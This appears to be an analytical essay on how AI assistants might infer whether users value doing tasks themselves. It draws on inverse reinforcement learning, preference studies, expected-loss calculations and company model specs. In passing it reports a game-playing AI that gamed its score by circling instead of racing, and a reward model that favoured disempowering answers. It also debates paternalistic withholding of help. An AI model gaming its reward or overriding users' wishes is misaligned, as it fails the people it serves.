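In reinforcement learning, a program receives a numerical reward for doing well and learns by trial and error to collect more of it. In 1998 the computer scientist Stuart Russell posed the reverse problem of watching someone act and working out what reward she is pursuing. *Algorithms for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Ng and Russell, 2000) gave some of the first methods for solving it.

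1. Describe the situations a person can be in, the actions open to her in each, and where each action leads.
2. Record what she does in each situation.
3. Assume that she always does whatever gets her the most reward.
4. Find every reward function, meaning every way of assigning rewards, that would make her behaviour the best available.
5. Choose one of these reward functions.

The last step is necessary because too many reward functions remain after the fourth. If every situation is worth zero to her, for example, any behaviour counts as the best available. Ng and Russell suggested choosing a reward function that makes her behaviour beat the alternatives by as much as possible. Two of their three methods require knowledge of what she would do in every situation, while the third uses a sample of what she has done.

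Suppose a navigation app saves Ruth five minutes on each trip. Let a be the value she puts on a saved minute and b the value she puts on finding her own way. She always uses the app, so 5a must be at least b. If a is 1, b could be 0, 2 or 4. But if a can't exceed 1 and b can't be negative, the app's advantage over going without it is largest when a is 1 and b is 0. The rule for choosing a reward function would therefore set b to 0, which matches the skeptic's claim that Ruth puts no value on finding her own way, although her trips fit a value of 4 just as well.

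Inverse reinforcement learning now works on a very large scale. *Massively Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning in Google Maps* (2023) describes a system that learned from hundreds of millions of recorded trips and improved the quality of suggested routes by 16% to 24%. The system had to learn which routes people prefer, but not whether they would rather have found the route themselves.

### Separating values from mistakes

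People don't always do what gets them the most of what they want, so later methods relaxed the third step. Many treat people as "noisily rational", meaning they usually choose the best option but sometimes make random mistakes, and make fewer when more is at stake. This works for occasional mistakes but not for repeated ones. If present bias leads someone to order a pizza every Thursday when she had planned to cook, a program designed to handle only random mistakes will infer that she prefers pizza.

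Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, asked whether a program could avoid such errors by learning a person's values and her mistakes together. They divided a person into a reward function R, which contains everything she wants, and a planner p, which turns her wants into actions and contains all her biases. An observer sees only the resulting behaviour, π:

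p(R) = π

They assumed the observer knows π perfectly and can already predict what Ruth would do in any situation. Even so, any reward function R can fit, because there is some planner that turns it into exactly the behaviour observed. Ruth's use of the app therefore has many possible explanations.

| What Ruth wants | How she acts on it |
|---|---|
| To use the app | She always does what gets her what she wants |
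| To avoid the app | She always does the opposite of what would get her what she wants |
| Nothing in particular | She uses the app whatever she wants |
| To find her own way when she has time | She acts fairly sensibly, but is often in a hurry |

Armstrong and Mindermann argue that preferring simple explanations, as scientists usually do when they have too many, makes the problem worse. The first three explanations in the table are about as simple as possible, because each requires little more than a list of what Ruth does. The fourth is more believable but needs a lot of detail about human psychology. In one experiment they mention, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. A realistic planner would have to account for facts like that.

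This is a problem for the skeptic, because the claim that choices are better evidence than statements depends on people being fairly good at choosing what they value. That may well be true, but no amount of dishwasher data could establish it. The result doesn't favour the skeptic's opponents either, because by the same reasoning someone who has never washed a plate might love washing up and be very bad at acting on that preference.

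The difficulty remains if we ask her, because answering is also a behavior. We can learn from her answer only if we assume something about how people arrive at their answers. Armstrong and Mindermann point out that people's judgements of their own values can change with the order of the questions.

In practice, people work out what others want all the time, often agree, and are presumably right fairly often. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share some assumptions about what others are likely to want and what counts as roughly sensible behaviour. They call these normative assumptions.

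Their example is a poker player, Alice, who holds a very strong hand. Only one pair of cards would let her opponent Bob beat her, but he is playing with great confidence. She calls his bet. She may expect to win, judging by her cards, and want the money. Or she may expect to lose, judging by Bob's confidence, and want to flatter him because she is attracted to him. Her call alone doesn't show which goal she has. We could watch what she does when she knows Bob's cards, but we would still be assuming that she plays well enough to get what she wants.

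Researchers have since moved from asking whether assumptions are necessary to asking how accurate they must be. In *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Skalse and Abate (2024) worked out how much ambiguity about what a person wants remains under each of the most common models of behaviour. They also showed exactly how far a person can depart from each model before a program that relies on that model draws false conclusions about what she wants.

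### The inversion problem

Many commercial systems predict what a person will choose and offer it to her, without trying to separate her values from her mistakes. *The Inversion Problem* (Kleinberg and colleagues, 2023) argues that this goes wrong whenever designers care about a mental state, such as a preference, but have data only on behaviour. It compares the designer to a submarine commander who can measure only how long sound takes to return, and needs physics to work out from this how far away things are. The designer similarly needs psychology to infer preferences from clicks.

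Their main example is an imaginary "smart pantry" that tracks what its owner eats and reorders it. The owner has trouble resisting Doritos, so he used to keep only a few small bags in the house. The pantry records how quickly he finishes them and orders larger bags, then more of them. It has correctly predicted what he will eat, but he now eats more Doritos than he wants to. More data on his snacking would improve the prediction but wouldn't fix this.

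An assistant could make a similar mistake about effort. Suppose it offers to order dinner whenever it predicts the user will accept. She will probably cook less often, and its records will seem to show that she cares less and less about cooking.

Kleinberg and colleagues also discuss an audit of Facebook in the United States and India. The algorithm for ordering posts gave a lower rank to those by friends of another race or religion, even after the auditors accounted for how interested users were in the content. Yet users said they valued these posts about as much as those by friends from their own group. People may not like to admit that they favour their own group, so the survey alone doesn't prove that the algorithm was wrong about them. But the auditors didn't find the same pattern in Facebook's suggestions of new friends, which people consider more carefully. In a laboratory experiment,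 time pressure also seemed to make the bias worse. This suggests that the algorithm had learned from hasty clicks.

*The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (2022) presents a mathematical model of a platform that wants to make its users happy but can see only how much they use it. Changes that increase use can make people happier or less happy, and the platform can even raise use steadily until people suddenly quit. So if a company's customers delegate more to an assistant every month, the company could be wrong to conclude that the assistant suits them.

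### A worked example

*Mind Modeling* (2026) recommends that a system keep several explanations of a person's behaviour and revise them as evidence comes in, rather than assume that a single pattern reveals a fixed trait. Probability theory provides a standard way to do this.

Suppose someone always uses a navigation app, and an assistant considers two explanations:

- **A:** She doesn't value finding her way.
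- **B:** She does value it, but is usually pressed for time.

The assistant starts by giving each explanation a probability of 0.5. It then needs the likelihood, which is how probable her behaviour would be under each explanation. Suppose constant use has a likelihood of 0.9 under A and 0.6 under B. Multiplying each starting probability by its likelihood gives 0.45 for A and 0.30 for B. Dividing B's 0.30 by the total of 0.75 gives B a new probability of 0.40, down from 0.5.

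Next, she says that she values finding her way. People sometimes say this when it isn't true, so the likelihood of her saying it is 0.3 under A and 0.8 under B. Then she goes on holiday and leaves the app off, which has a likelihood of 0.1 under A and 0.5 under B. The assistant repeats the calculation after each observation, starting from the latest probabilities.

| Evidence | Likelihood under A | Likelihood under B | Probability of B afterwards |
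|---|---|---|---|
| None yet | – | – | 0.50 |
| She always uses the app | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.40 |
| She says she values finding her way | 0.3 | 0.8 | 0.64 |
| She leaves the app off on holiday | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.90 |

The effect of each piece of evidence depends on the ratio of its likelihoods under A and B. Her constant use of the app favours A by only 1.5 to 1, because a busy person who loves navigating would probably use it too. Her statement favours B by about 2.7 to 1, and her choice on holiday favours B by 5 to 1. That choice is the best evidence that she values the effort, and it is informative because she wasn't in a hurry when she made it. Without her statement, the probability of B would still have reached 0.77.

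Adding more of the same data can make the assistant worse if it treats each week as separate evidence. If the school run makes her hurry in the first week, it probably makes her hurry in the other nine as well, so the assistant learns little more from ten weeks of the same journeys than from one. If it counted ten weeks of constant use as ten separate pieces of evidence, each favouring A by 1.5 to 1, the probability of B would fall below 0.02 before she said anything or went on holiday.

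The assistant also can't discover an explanation that isn't on its list. She may value finding her way and have plenty of time, but turn on the app out of habit as soon as she sits down. With only A and B to choose from, the assistant would have to treat her as either indifferent or busy.

### Where would the likelihoods come from?

The likelihoods in this example are invented, and the result depends heavily on them. Suppose most people like to sound self-reliant, so the likelihood of her statement under A is 0.7 instead of 0.3, and many people switch the app off abroad to avoid data charges, so the likelihood of the holiday choice under A is 0.4 instead of 0.1. The same three observations would leave the probability of B at 0.49, and the assistant would have learned almost nothing.

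Armstrong and Mindermann's result applies here too, because these likelihoods are undefined until someone specifies how people turn what they want into what they do. One way is to use a model of planning. For each set of beliefs and goals a person might have, a program works out what she would do, and so how likely her actual behaviour was. *MindZero* (2026) notes that this can take too much computation in realistic settings, since there is no limit to the beliefs and goals a person might have.

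In a common version of noisy rationality, each extra unit of value multiplies the odds of choosing an option over the alternative by about 2.7. To produce the example's likelihoods of constant use, the app would have to be worth about 2.2 units more than going without it under A, and 0.4 units more under B. The designer would still need a reason to believe those values.

Surveys could help estimate how people's choices relate to what they value. Kleinberg and colleagues suggest asking a small sample of people questions that make them reflect, comparing their answers with their behaviour, and applying the results to a much larger group. Researchers might ask 1,000 drivers how much they value finding their way, then see who switches off the app on holiday. If half of those who value it switch off the app, and a tenth of those who don't, the likelihoods are 0.5 and 0.1. This method uses statements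 to decide how to interpret choices, but designers could check some of the statements, for example by asking the questions anonymously.

Designers can also compare behaviours that take different amounts of thought. Accepting a suggested route takes one tap, whereas turning off automatic directions in the settings takes some deliberation. If a driver does both, her quick taps are probably a poor guide to what she wants. Kleinberg and colleagues warn that more deliberate behaviour can also be biased, so a designer can't just ignore the taps and trust the deliberate choices.

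*Algorithms as A Vehicle to Reflective Equilibrium* (Ludwig, Mullainathan and colleagues, 2025) describes what people do as the choice they would make after careful thought, plus an error. Economists who rely on revealed preference assume that the error is roughly zero. Typical recommender systems are built on the assumption that errors average out among similar people in similar situations. Policymakers who nudge people, for instance by enrolling them in a pension unless they object, assume that most people err in the same direction.

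Ludwig and colleagues propose testing for error by giving a small random sample of users extra information and suggestions. Users whose choices already reflect careful thought should be less likely to change them. Researchers did something similar when they redesigned New York City's court summons. With the old form, 47% of the people in one analysis failed to appear in court, and the courts treated this as deliberate. A clearer form reduced failures to appear by seven percentage points, so some people had missed court because they didn't understand the old one, though most of the failures remained.

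### Do choices or instructions tell an AI more?

*Should I State or Should I Show?* (Ellis and Huang, 2026) compared choices and statements directly. The researchers asked 267 Americans to choose between lotteries in 13 pairs, some of which offered a certain or likely prize against a larger, riskier one. The participants then wrote instructions for an AI that would make such choices for them. They had good reason to write helpful instructions, because their bonus could depend on what the AI chose. Finally, they chose between lotteries in 13 new pairs. The researchers gave each person's earlier choices to one copy of Claude Opus 4.5 and the same person's instructions to another, and had both predict the new choices.

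| What the AI received | New choices predicted correctly |
|---|---|
| Nothing about the person | 65% |
| Her written instructions | 71% |
| Instructions that an AI wrote from her choices | 73% |
| Her 13 earlier choices | 74% |

Two earlier choices from the more difficult pairs were enough to match the written instructions. Two easy choices got the AI only to 68%, presumably because nearly everyone makes them the same way.

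The written instructions seem to fall short because people find it hard to describe their preferences. Their instructions averaged 239 characters, while those the AI wrote from their choices averaged 1,546 and worked almost as well as the choices. Even so, the AI gained six percentage points from people's own instructions, compared with nine from their choices. For 28% of participants, their own instructions worked better than their choices.

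This is good evidence that choices are useful, but the experiment can't settle the argument about effort. Ellis and Huang defined success as predicting what people chose, so an AI that reproduced someone's mistakes would get credit for them. Suppose a woman tells her assistant to help her cook on Thursdays, then orders pizza on nine Thursdays out of ten. An AI that predicted her choices from her past orders would be right 90% of the time, and one that relied on her instructions would be right 10% of the time. Those scores don't measure which AI would serve her better. Ellis and Huang acknowledge that people's true preferences may be unclear when present bias or the wish to look good leads them to say one thing and do another.

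The lottery choices didn't test whether people value effort either. Choosing one lottery takes no more work than choosing the other, and nobody's sense of who she is depends on making that choice herself. People may find it easier to explain that they want to write their own novel than to say exactly how much risk they will accept for an extra dollar.

People were also poor judges of which method suited them. Among participants for whom one copy of the AI did better than the other, only 56% chose the better one to act for them, which isn't reliably better than guessing. So a designer can't solve the problem just by letting users decide whether the assistant should learn from their choices or their statements.

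When Ellis and Huang gave AI models information about people's choices and written instructions that conflicted with it, Claude followed the instructions 67% of the time and OpenAI's GPT-5.4 followed them 49% of the time. Companies' products therefore already differ in how much weight they give to what people say, whether or not anyone at the companies intended this.

### Broad priorities and specific requests

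A statement can also seem uninformative because a researcher has measured the wrong thing. *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) studied 1,396 people who had said how important accuracy, creativity, safety and other qualities of AI answers were to them. They then rated 29,347 answers from 21 AI models on a scale of 1 to 100, usually comparing several answers to the same prompt.

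Length, which the survey hadn't asked about, was the feature most strongly associated with high ratings. An increase of one standard deviation in length went with about 5.6 more points. People's stated priorities seemed to have almost no connection with their ratings when the researchers measured each quality from the text. For example, people who said they cared more about accuracy showed no clear preference for answers that scored higher on the text measure of accuracy.

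However, that measure was the number of figures and capitalised words per 100 words, which is a crude guide to whether an answer is accurate. Chen and colleagues therefore used other participants' opinions of each model instead. People who said they cared relatively more about a quality tended to give higher ratings to models that others thought were strong on it. So their statements were informative, although the other participants' opinions were averages for each model rather than judgements of each answer. Counting someone's household appliances would be a similarly crude test of whether she means it when she says she likes doing things herself.

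Specific requests were more useful for predicting how people reacted to length. Those who had asked for shorter answers in earlier conversations gave length less weight in later ratings, while people's relative priorities among the broad qualities had no detectable relationship to the weight they gave it. An assistant might likewise learn more from "don't give me directions to my mother's house" than from a general remark about independence. Chen and colleagues didn't study requests of that kind, though, and their software detected requests for shorter answers from only 7% of participants.

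The researchers tried to predict which answers people would prefer. A model that used no personal information put 65.8% of pairs in the right order. Adding the most helpful personal information raised this by only 0.13 percentage points, while using a better general model raised it by 1.11. People differed from one another in lasting ways, but a typical participant had only six conversations, too few to show what was distinctive about her. With so little information, an assistant would treat someone who loves finding her way much like everyone else. An assistant that had worked with her for years might do better. The ratings also date from 2023, when the models were much weaker.

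### When people approve of answers they may regret

Developers also train chatbots partly on ratings, such as a click on a thumbs-up button. Users make these judgements quickly, before they know how the advice will turn out.

Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, examined 1.5 million conversations with Claude from a week in December 2025. They looked for "disempowerment potential", the risk that a conversation would leave someone with false beliefs, or lead them to judge or act in ways that don't fit their own values. Severe cases of each type appeared in fewer than one conversation in a thousand. Moderate or severe cases made up about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, compared with less than 1% of those about software.

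Some of these users handed over things that many people would consider central to their lives. In one group of conversations, people had Claude write their romantic messages word for word, sometimes over more than 100 exchanges, and appeared to send them with few or no changes. A few users later said they regretted sending messages Claude had drafted, saying things like "it wasn't me". Someone who saw only the requests would have concluded that these people were happy to let a machine speak for them.

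In a separate set of user-rated conversations, those with moderate or severe disempowerment potential received a higher share of thumbs-up than average. Training a chatbot to earn as many thumbs-up as possible could therefore make such conversations more common. Sharma and colleagues also tested a program that scores answers for use in training. It sometimes gave the more disempowering answer the higher score, although its developers had trained it to give high scores to helpful, honest and harmless answers.

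The ratings don't show that people like being disempowered. Users rate only some conversations, and someone who is upset may be especially grateful for a confident answer. The researchers also couldn't see how the same person would have rated a different reply. They allow that some people may have a lasting wish to defer to someone else, in which case the high ratings would reflect what those people want. Regret is also hard to count, because a person who regrets sending a message may never tell the chatbot.

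Sharma and colleagues don't treat every lost skill as a harm. In their view, sailors who can no longer navigate by the stars because they have GPS aren't disempowered, since they can still see the world accurately and act on their values. The same would be true of most drivers who forget their routes. It might not be true of a driver who values finding her own way, and giving the app a thumbs-up for the quickest route wouldn't show whether she does.

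## Which evidence should count when choices and statements conflict?

Even if an assistant is 95% sure that Ruth will accept directions to her mother's house, she might accept them and later wish she had found the way herself. Engineers have to decide what counts as serving her before they can judge whether the directions did.

Suppose Ruth uses an assistant for research, and in January she told it never to write any of her prose. On a bad morning in June, she is stuck on chapter nine and asks it to write the rest of the chapter. Her request is a choice, since she could have taken a break instead. It is also a statement that contradicts what she said in January.

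Gabriel (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment*, distinguishes six things an AI system could follow: a person's instructions, the intentions behind them, the preferences her behaviour reveals, the preferences she would have if she were rational and informed, her interests, and moral values. In the dispute about effort, a system could follow four main standards: what Ruth chooses, what she says, what she would want if she knew more, or what she approves of after thinking about it (reflective endorsement). Gabriel uses "reflective endorsement" for moral principles that people with different beliefs could all accept, but a person can also endorse or reject her own habits.

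### Following choices

Ruth's choices are easy to record, and she doesn't have to explain them. Gabriel notes that a system can use such choices to respond in real time, and that welfare economists have studied the approach extensively. There is also a moral argument for giving people what they choose, which is that it avoids lecturing them or assuming that someone else knows better.

But Gabriel sees no clear reason why revealed preferences should have authority over what a system does. People sometimes choose things that harm them, and Gabriel quotes Sen's remark that someone who has had few opportunities may be more easily reconciled to going without. For example, a woman who has worked double shifts for twenty years may want to write fiction without ever having written a page. A system that followed her choices would have no evidence of that wish, even after she retired.

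This standard is also hard to apply to rare decisions. Ruth decides about the dishwasher every night, but she may decide only once whether to hand over the writing of a novel. Her months at the notebook suggest that she wants to write it herself, but her request in June suggests otherwise. A system trained to make offers that people accept would probably write the chapter and then offer to write chapter ten.

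### Following statements

A statement can cover a situation that has never come up. In January, Ruth could say what she wanted to happen on a morning in June, and the assistant could not have learned that from any record of her choices. Following her statements also treats her as the authority on her own life.

The obvious danger is taking people's statements too literally. In one of Gabriel's examples, an AI system trained to score highly in a racing game did so by going round in circles without finishing the race. An assistant that took "I like doing things myself" just as literally would leave all the dishes for the person to wash. Most researchers therefore want systems to follow what people mean.

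That helps with the plates but not with chapter nine, because in January Ruth meant to write every word and in June she means to be rid of the chapter. Always following her latest statement would keep her from protecting her plan against a bad morning, and always following her earliest would keep her from ever changing her mind.

### Following informed preferences

This standard corrects for choices based on factual mistakes. Some of the Turkish students, for example, would presumably have used their chatbot differently if they had known they were learning less. Gabriel thinks informed preferences may also be closer to what people really want.

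Nobody can observe the preferences people would have if they were fully informed, so a designer has to decide how to adjust the preferences they actually show. This is manageable for the navigation app, because researchers can give drivers the facts and see what they do. But a fully informed Ruth would know how both versions of the novel would turn out and how she would feel about each in ten years. One designer might suppose that she would take the better chapter, and another that she would regret taking it, and neither could prove the other wrong.

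Knowing more doesn't necessarily make people value effort. Gabriel cites the philosopher David Hume's view that full information and good reasoning are compatible with any aim. Someone could understand exactly what she would lose by never cooking again and still be delighted to stop.

### Following reflective endorsement

Here Ruth herself can think about her habits and say which she approves of, so the designer doesn't have to imagine a better-informed version of her. She may say that she is glad to have the dishwasher, that she uses the navigation app mostly out of habit and would like to use it less, and that she would hate to have let a machine write her book. Her judgement then determines which of her choices and remarks the designer should take seriously.

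But a considered answer is still a statement, so guilt or the wish to sound admirable can distort it too. People also rarely reflect on small habits, so an assistant will often have to guess what someone would say after reflection, which raises some of the same problems as informed preferences. As with regret, a person's answer deserves more trust if she acts on it.

| Standard | Dishwasher | Navigation app | Chapter nine |
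|---|---|---|---|
| Choices | Run it | Give directions on every trip | Write it, unless her months at the notebook count for more |
| Statements | Run it, if the system takes her remarks sensibly | Stay silent if she has said she likes finding her way | Depends on whether January or June counts |
| Informed preferences | Run it | Give directions in strange cities, perhaps not near home | Unclear |
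| Reflective endorsement | Run it | Ask which trips she wants to manage alone | Remind her of January, then do as she decides |

All four standards favour running the dishwasher, so that case doesn't help us choose between the standards. Reflective endorsement seems best for the harder cases. It lets Ruth correct her choices as well as her statements, and designers can still use both as evidence of what she would endorse.

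### Should an assistant aim at preferences at all?

*The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) describes an emerging consensus that revealed preferences are not enough to align an AI system with people's values. Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, go further and argue that preferences of any kind are the wrong target. In their view, people work out what they prefer from their values and reasons, often when a choice comes up, rather than consulting a finished ranking of everything they might want. On this account, preferences are useful evidence about values but should not be an AI system's goal.

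Zhi-Xuan and colleagues accept that a single score can represent what someone wants in a narrow setting. People can usually balance quality against cost when buying groceries, or time against comfort when planning a trip. But they doubt that such scores carry over from one part of life to another, because some options may not be comparable. Pricing an hour of Ruth's writing at $30 and an hour of washing up at $20 assumes she can compare them. That seems reasonable for an evening's chores, but less so if she has to choose between finishing the novel and looking after her mother.

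They propose that a general-purpose assistant should aim to be a good assistant, much as a doctor aims to be a good doctor. A good assistant isn't too sure it knows what someone wants, and doesn't assume that her preferences in one setting apply in another. It helps her make hard choices without pretending to know the answer. It recognises that her values can take priority over her immediate requests, and leaves her free to change those values.

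An assistant like this wouldn't infer what Ruth wants for her novel from her choices in the kitchen. But people disagree about what good assistance is. A good secretary types the letter for you, while a good tutor has you write it yourself. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues think society will have to settle the details, and they acknowledge that the assistant would still need to learn each user's preferences.

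*What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?* (2024) suggests a way to look for the values behind preferences. It defines values as criteria that people use in choosing and that are "not merely instrumental". Process value fits this definition well. Researchers can then ask people about choices they made according to their values. Ruth might describe rejecting a friend's clever ending because she wanted to work one out herself. Her account would be better evidence than a general remark about effort or a record of her choices without her reasons.

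### Reliance that a person would endorse

Anthropic already uses a version of reflective endorsement in a document about how Claude should behave, which it uses in training Claude. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) states that "acceptable forms of reliance are those that a person would endorse on reflection". For example, someone who asks for a piece of code may not want to learn how to write it, but the situation is different if she has said that she wants to improve her own abilities.

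Claude should normally write the code, and the skeptic would have little reason to object. If the person says they want to learn, what counts as help changes. The weakness of this approach is that most people who ask for code haven't reflected on whether to rely on Claude, so Claude has to guess what they would want if they had. It will sometimes guess wrong about people who want to learn but never say so.

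Askell and colleagues also tell Claude to consider whether reliance is in a person's interest, which isn't always the same as whether she would endorse it. Someone might be content, on reflection, to have Claude as her only source of emotional support. In that case, they want Claude to support her while showing that it cares about her having other people to turn to.

Askell and colleagues also limit how far Claude should second-guess people. They tell it to respect people's right to make decisions about their own lives, to avoid assuming too much about what they "really" want, and to ask when a request is truly ambiguous. They warn that being unhelpful is never automatically safe. In one example that would suit Ruth, a user asks for help with the flow of an essay, and Claude shouldn't make substantive changes to the content. Claude can protect the part of the work she wants to do by reading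 her request carefully, without any theory of her deeper values.

OpenAI's equivalent document, the Model Spec (OpenAI, 2025), gives more prominence to instructions. Models should assume by default that users have a weak preference for self-actualization, but this assumption must not override instructions with more authority. If a request seems to go against the user's interests, a model may push back politely and should then respect the user's decision.

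In one of OpenAI's examples, a developer sets up a maths tutor to give hints to a 14- or 15-year-old, who tells it to ignore its instructions and solve the problem. The tutor should keep giving hints because the developer's instructions outrank the student's, so the student has to make the effort whether or not he endorses it. Schools routinely treat teenagers this way, but an adult would need to have agreed to it.

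The Model Spec also says that when a user's instructions conflict, the later one normally replaces the earlier one, so Ruth's June request for chapter nine would take precedence. But OpenAI also wants its models to check before doing anything with serious downsides if an instruction seems to conflict with the user's other intentions. A model that followed both rules might mention what Ruth said in January and write the chapter if she still wanted it. Claude would probably do much the same.

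*Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) explains why OpenAI relies so heavily on instructions. If OpenAI's view of what is good for society determined which instructions its models obeyed, the company would be judging moral questions for a very large number of people. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* list a section added in October 2025 that discourages emotional reliance on the assistant. The main changes of August 2026 concerned teenagers, false premises and being clear about what a model can do, not adults who hand over work they could do themselves.

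Both documents describe what the companies are aiming for. Anthropic and OpenAI each acknowledge that their models don't always behave as intended.

### How sure should the assistant be?

An assistant usually has to act without knowing whether someone values doing a task herself. Let q be the probability that she does. Let L1 be her loss if she values doing the task but the assistant does it, and L2 her loss if she would happily have handed it over but the assistant holds back.

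If the assistant does the task, the expected loss is qL1. If it holds back, the expected loss is (1 − q)L2. Doing the task is better when qL1 is less than (1 − q)L2, which gives the rule:

q < L2/(L1 + L2)

The losses below are invented, but they show how much the answer depends on what is at stake.

| Task | L1 | L2 | Do the task if q is below |
|---|---|---|---|
| Washing the dishes | 1 | 4 | 0.80 |
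| Giving directions on a hurried weekday | 2 | 6 | 0.75 |
| Giving directions on a free Sunday | 2 | 1 | 0.33 |
| Writing the novel | 50 | 5 | 0.09 |

The assistant should run the dishwasher even if it thinks Ruth probably likes washing up, because missing one evening of it matters so little. But it should write her novel only if it is at least 91% sure that she doesn't care about writing it herself. If it thought there was a 40% chance that she values finding her own way, it would give her directions on the weekday but not on the Sunday.

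It can also ask Ruth. Suppose q is 0.10 for the novel. Writing it has an expected loss of 0.10 × 50 = 5, and holding back has one of 0.90 × 5 = 4.5. If a question causes Ruth a loss of 1 in time and annoyance, and she answers truthfully, asking is much better than either. With these losses, asking is worthwhile whenever q is between 0.02 and 0.80. It is never worthwhile for the dishes, because the better of the other two options never has an expected loss above 0.8.

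Her answer doesn't have to be very reliable. Suppose that 90% of people who value writing say so, and that 20% of those who don't value it say they do because it sounds good. The expected loss from acting on her answer would then be 1.4. Asking the question adds a loss of 1, for a total of 2.4, which is still well below 4.5.

Rather than asking Ruth about the novel every morning, it makes more sense to ask once, remember her answer, and ask again only if something changes. OpenAI warns that people who constantly have to confirm trivial actions may start approving everything out of habit.

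An assistant can also reduce L1 by doing things that are easy to undo. OpenAI wants its models to prefer reversible actions, such as archiving old emails when a user asks the model to delete them. Putting a draft of chapter nine in a separate file is safer than adding it to the manuscript, although Ruth can't forget a scene once she has read it.

The rule doesn't replace the four standards, because someone still has to decide what counts as a loss. A company that counted a loss only when a user rejected an offer would give L1 a low value for anything people tend to accept, and its assistant would in effect follow choices. Under reflective endorsement, L1 depends on how much Ruth would mind after thinking about it. If L1 for the novel were 20 instead of 50, the threshold would be 0.20, and an assistant that couldn't ask would go ahead at a q of 0.10. A company that earns more when people delegate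 more has a reason to prefer the lower figure.

### Is this paternalism?

Ruth is an adult, and on that morning in June she asked for a chapter. She may have good reasons the assistant doesn't know about. Her mother may be ill, or she may have decided that the book matters less than sleep. A program that responds by asking about her deeper values treats her like a child. Appealing to what she would endorse on reflection makes this worse, because whatever she asks for, someone can claim that a calmer Ruth would have wanted something else, and she can't disprove it.

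The burden would also fall unevenly. Someone with two jobs and three children has less time for worthwhile struggles than the people who design chatbots. Someone with dyslexia may have struggled through writing for years only because there was no alternative. If Whillans and colleagues are right that many people buy less convenience than would make them happy, an assistant that favoured effort would make that mistake worse. And because hundreds of millions of people use these systems, even a slight bias would impose one company's idea of a good life on a large part of the world.

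Following people's interests instead of their wishes could be even worse. Gabriel describes some philosophers' view that devoting one's life to counting blades of grass is irrational because the goal is worthless. An assistant designed on that principle might also treat writing a novel that nobody will publish as irrational.

Much of this objection is right. If someone has given no sign that she wants to do an ordinary task herself, the assistant should do it without comment. It shouldn't make her justify a request, and it shouldn't refuse to help because effort would be good for her.

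But an assistant that offers to do everything also influences people, for example when a company puts a "Write this for me" button at the top of every blank page. Ruth's instruction in January was also her own decision, and an assistant that ignored it would be overriding her too. She can answer a one-line reminder in a few seconds and still get the chapter if she wants it.

The best safeguard is to leave the easy option available. If someone has said that she wants to learn Latin, the assistant can start with hints and give her the full translation as soon as she asks. If it guesses wrong, she only has to make one extra request. For the novel, if Ruth can get a draft whenever she asks, L2 might fall from 5 to 0.5. The threshold then drops to about 0.01, so the assistant should nearly always wait for her to ask.

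Some people would rather not have the easy option so close. In Fudenberg and Levine's model, resisting a tool is unpleasant even for someone who never uses it. To make resisting easier, Ruth could tell the assistant in January to write her prose only if she asks two days in a row. When she asks in June, it would remind her of the arrangement and wait. If she asks again the next day, she has probably changed her mind, and it should write the chapter. Because she chose this delay and can end it, it isn't paternalism in the usual sense, though it would be a nuisance if she needed the chapter that afternoon.

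### When the help changes what people want

An assistant can also change the preferences it is trying to learn. Suppose a man writes to his brother every month. An hour of writing is worth $14 to him, and an hour of his time is normally worth $12 in other uses, so he writes the letters himself. During a busy spring, his time is worth $20 an hour, and he lets a free assistant write them. By summer his time is worth $12 again, but he is out of practice and struggles to write. An hour of writing is now worth only $9 to him, so he keeps using the assistant.

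He never chose something he valued less at the time, yet after three busy months he had lost a habit he valued. He is indifferent in July partly because of the help he had in the spring, like the driver who stops enjoying finding her way after years of using an app.

*Constructive Alignment* (Kanwal and Tran, 2026) reviews evidence that this kind of change is common. After choosing, people often come to value the chosen option more and the rejected one less, especially if their preferences were weak or uncertain to begin with. The wish to write one's own letters may often be weak enough to change this way. Ruth's wish to write her novel is probably stronger, though a year of accepting drafts might weaken it. Asking people about their preferences also affects those preferences, because people partly form them while answering.

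Kanwal and Tran therefore want developers to consider how an AI system affects people's preferences over time, as well as whether it satisfies them now. They think it should change preferences only in ways that people endorse on reflection, and without manipulation. This is a sensible aim, but reflective endorsement doesn't settle which answer should count in the case of the man with the letters. In July he may sincerely say that he is glad to be rid of them, though in March he would have been sorry to hear it.

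Informed preferences don't settle the conflict either. As Zhi-Xuan and colleagues point out, when someone's values drift without her learning anything new, her later preferences are no better informed than her earlier ones. But it would be wrong to always favor the earlier ones, because people sometimes practise an art in order to come to appreciate it. A beginner on the violin may dislike her first month, and an assistant that tried to preserve her current tastes would advise her to stop.

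It helps to know whether a convenience changed what people like. Researchers could take 1,000 people who say they like writing their own letters and give half of them an assistant that drafts letters automatically and the other half an assistant that drafts only on request. If 40% of the first group and 70% of the second still liked writing letters a year later, automatic drafts would have lowered the share by 30 percentage points. The assistant's maker could then tell people this result before they chose a setting. Anyone who still chose automatic drafts would at least know that they might stop liking writing letters.

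The man could also have protected himself by telling the assistant in March to stop at the end of June. He would then have had to write July's letter himself or decide he no longer wanted to.
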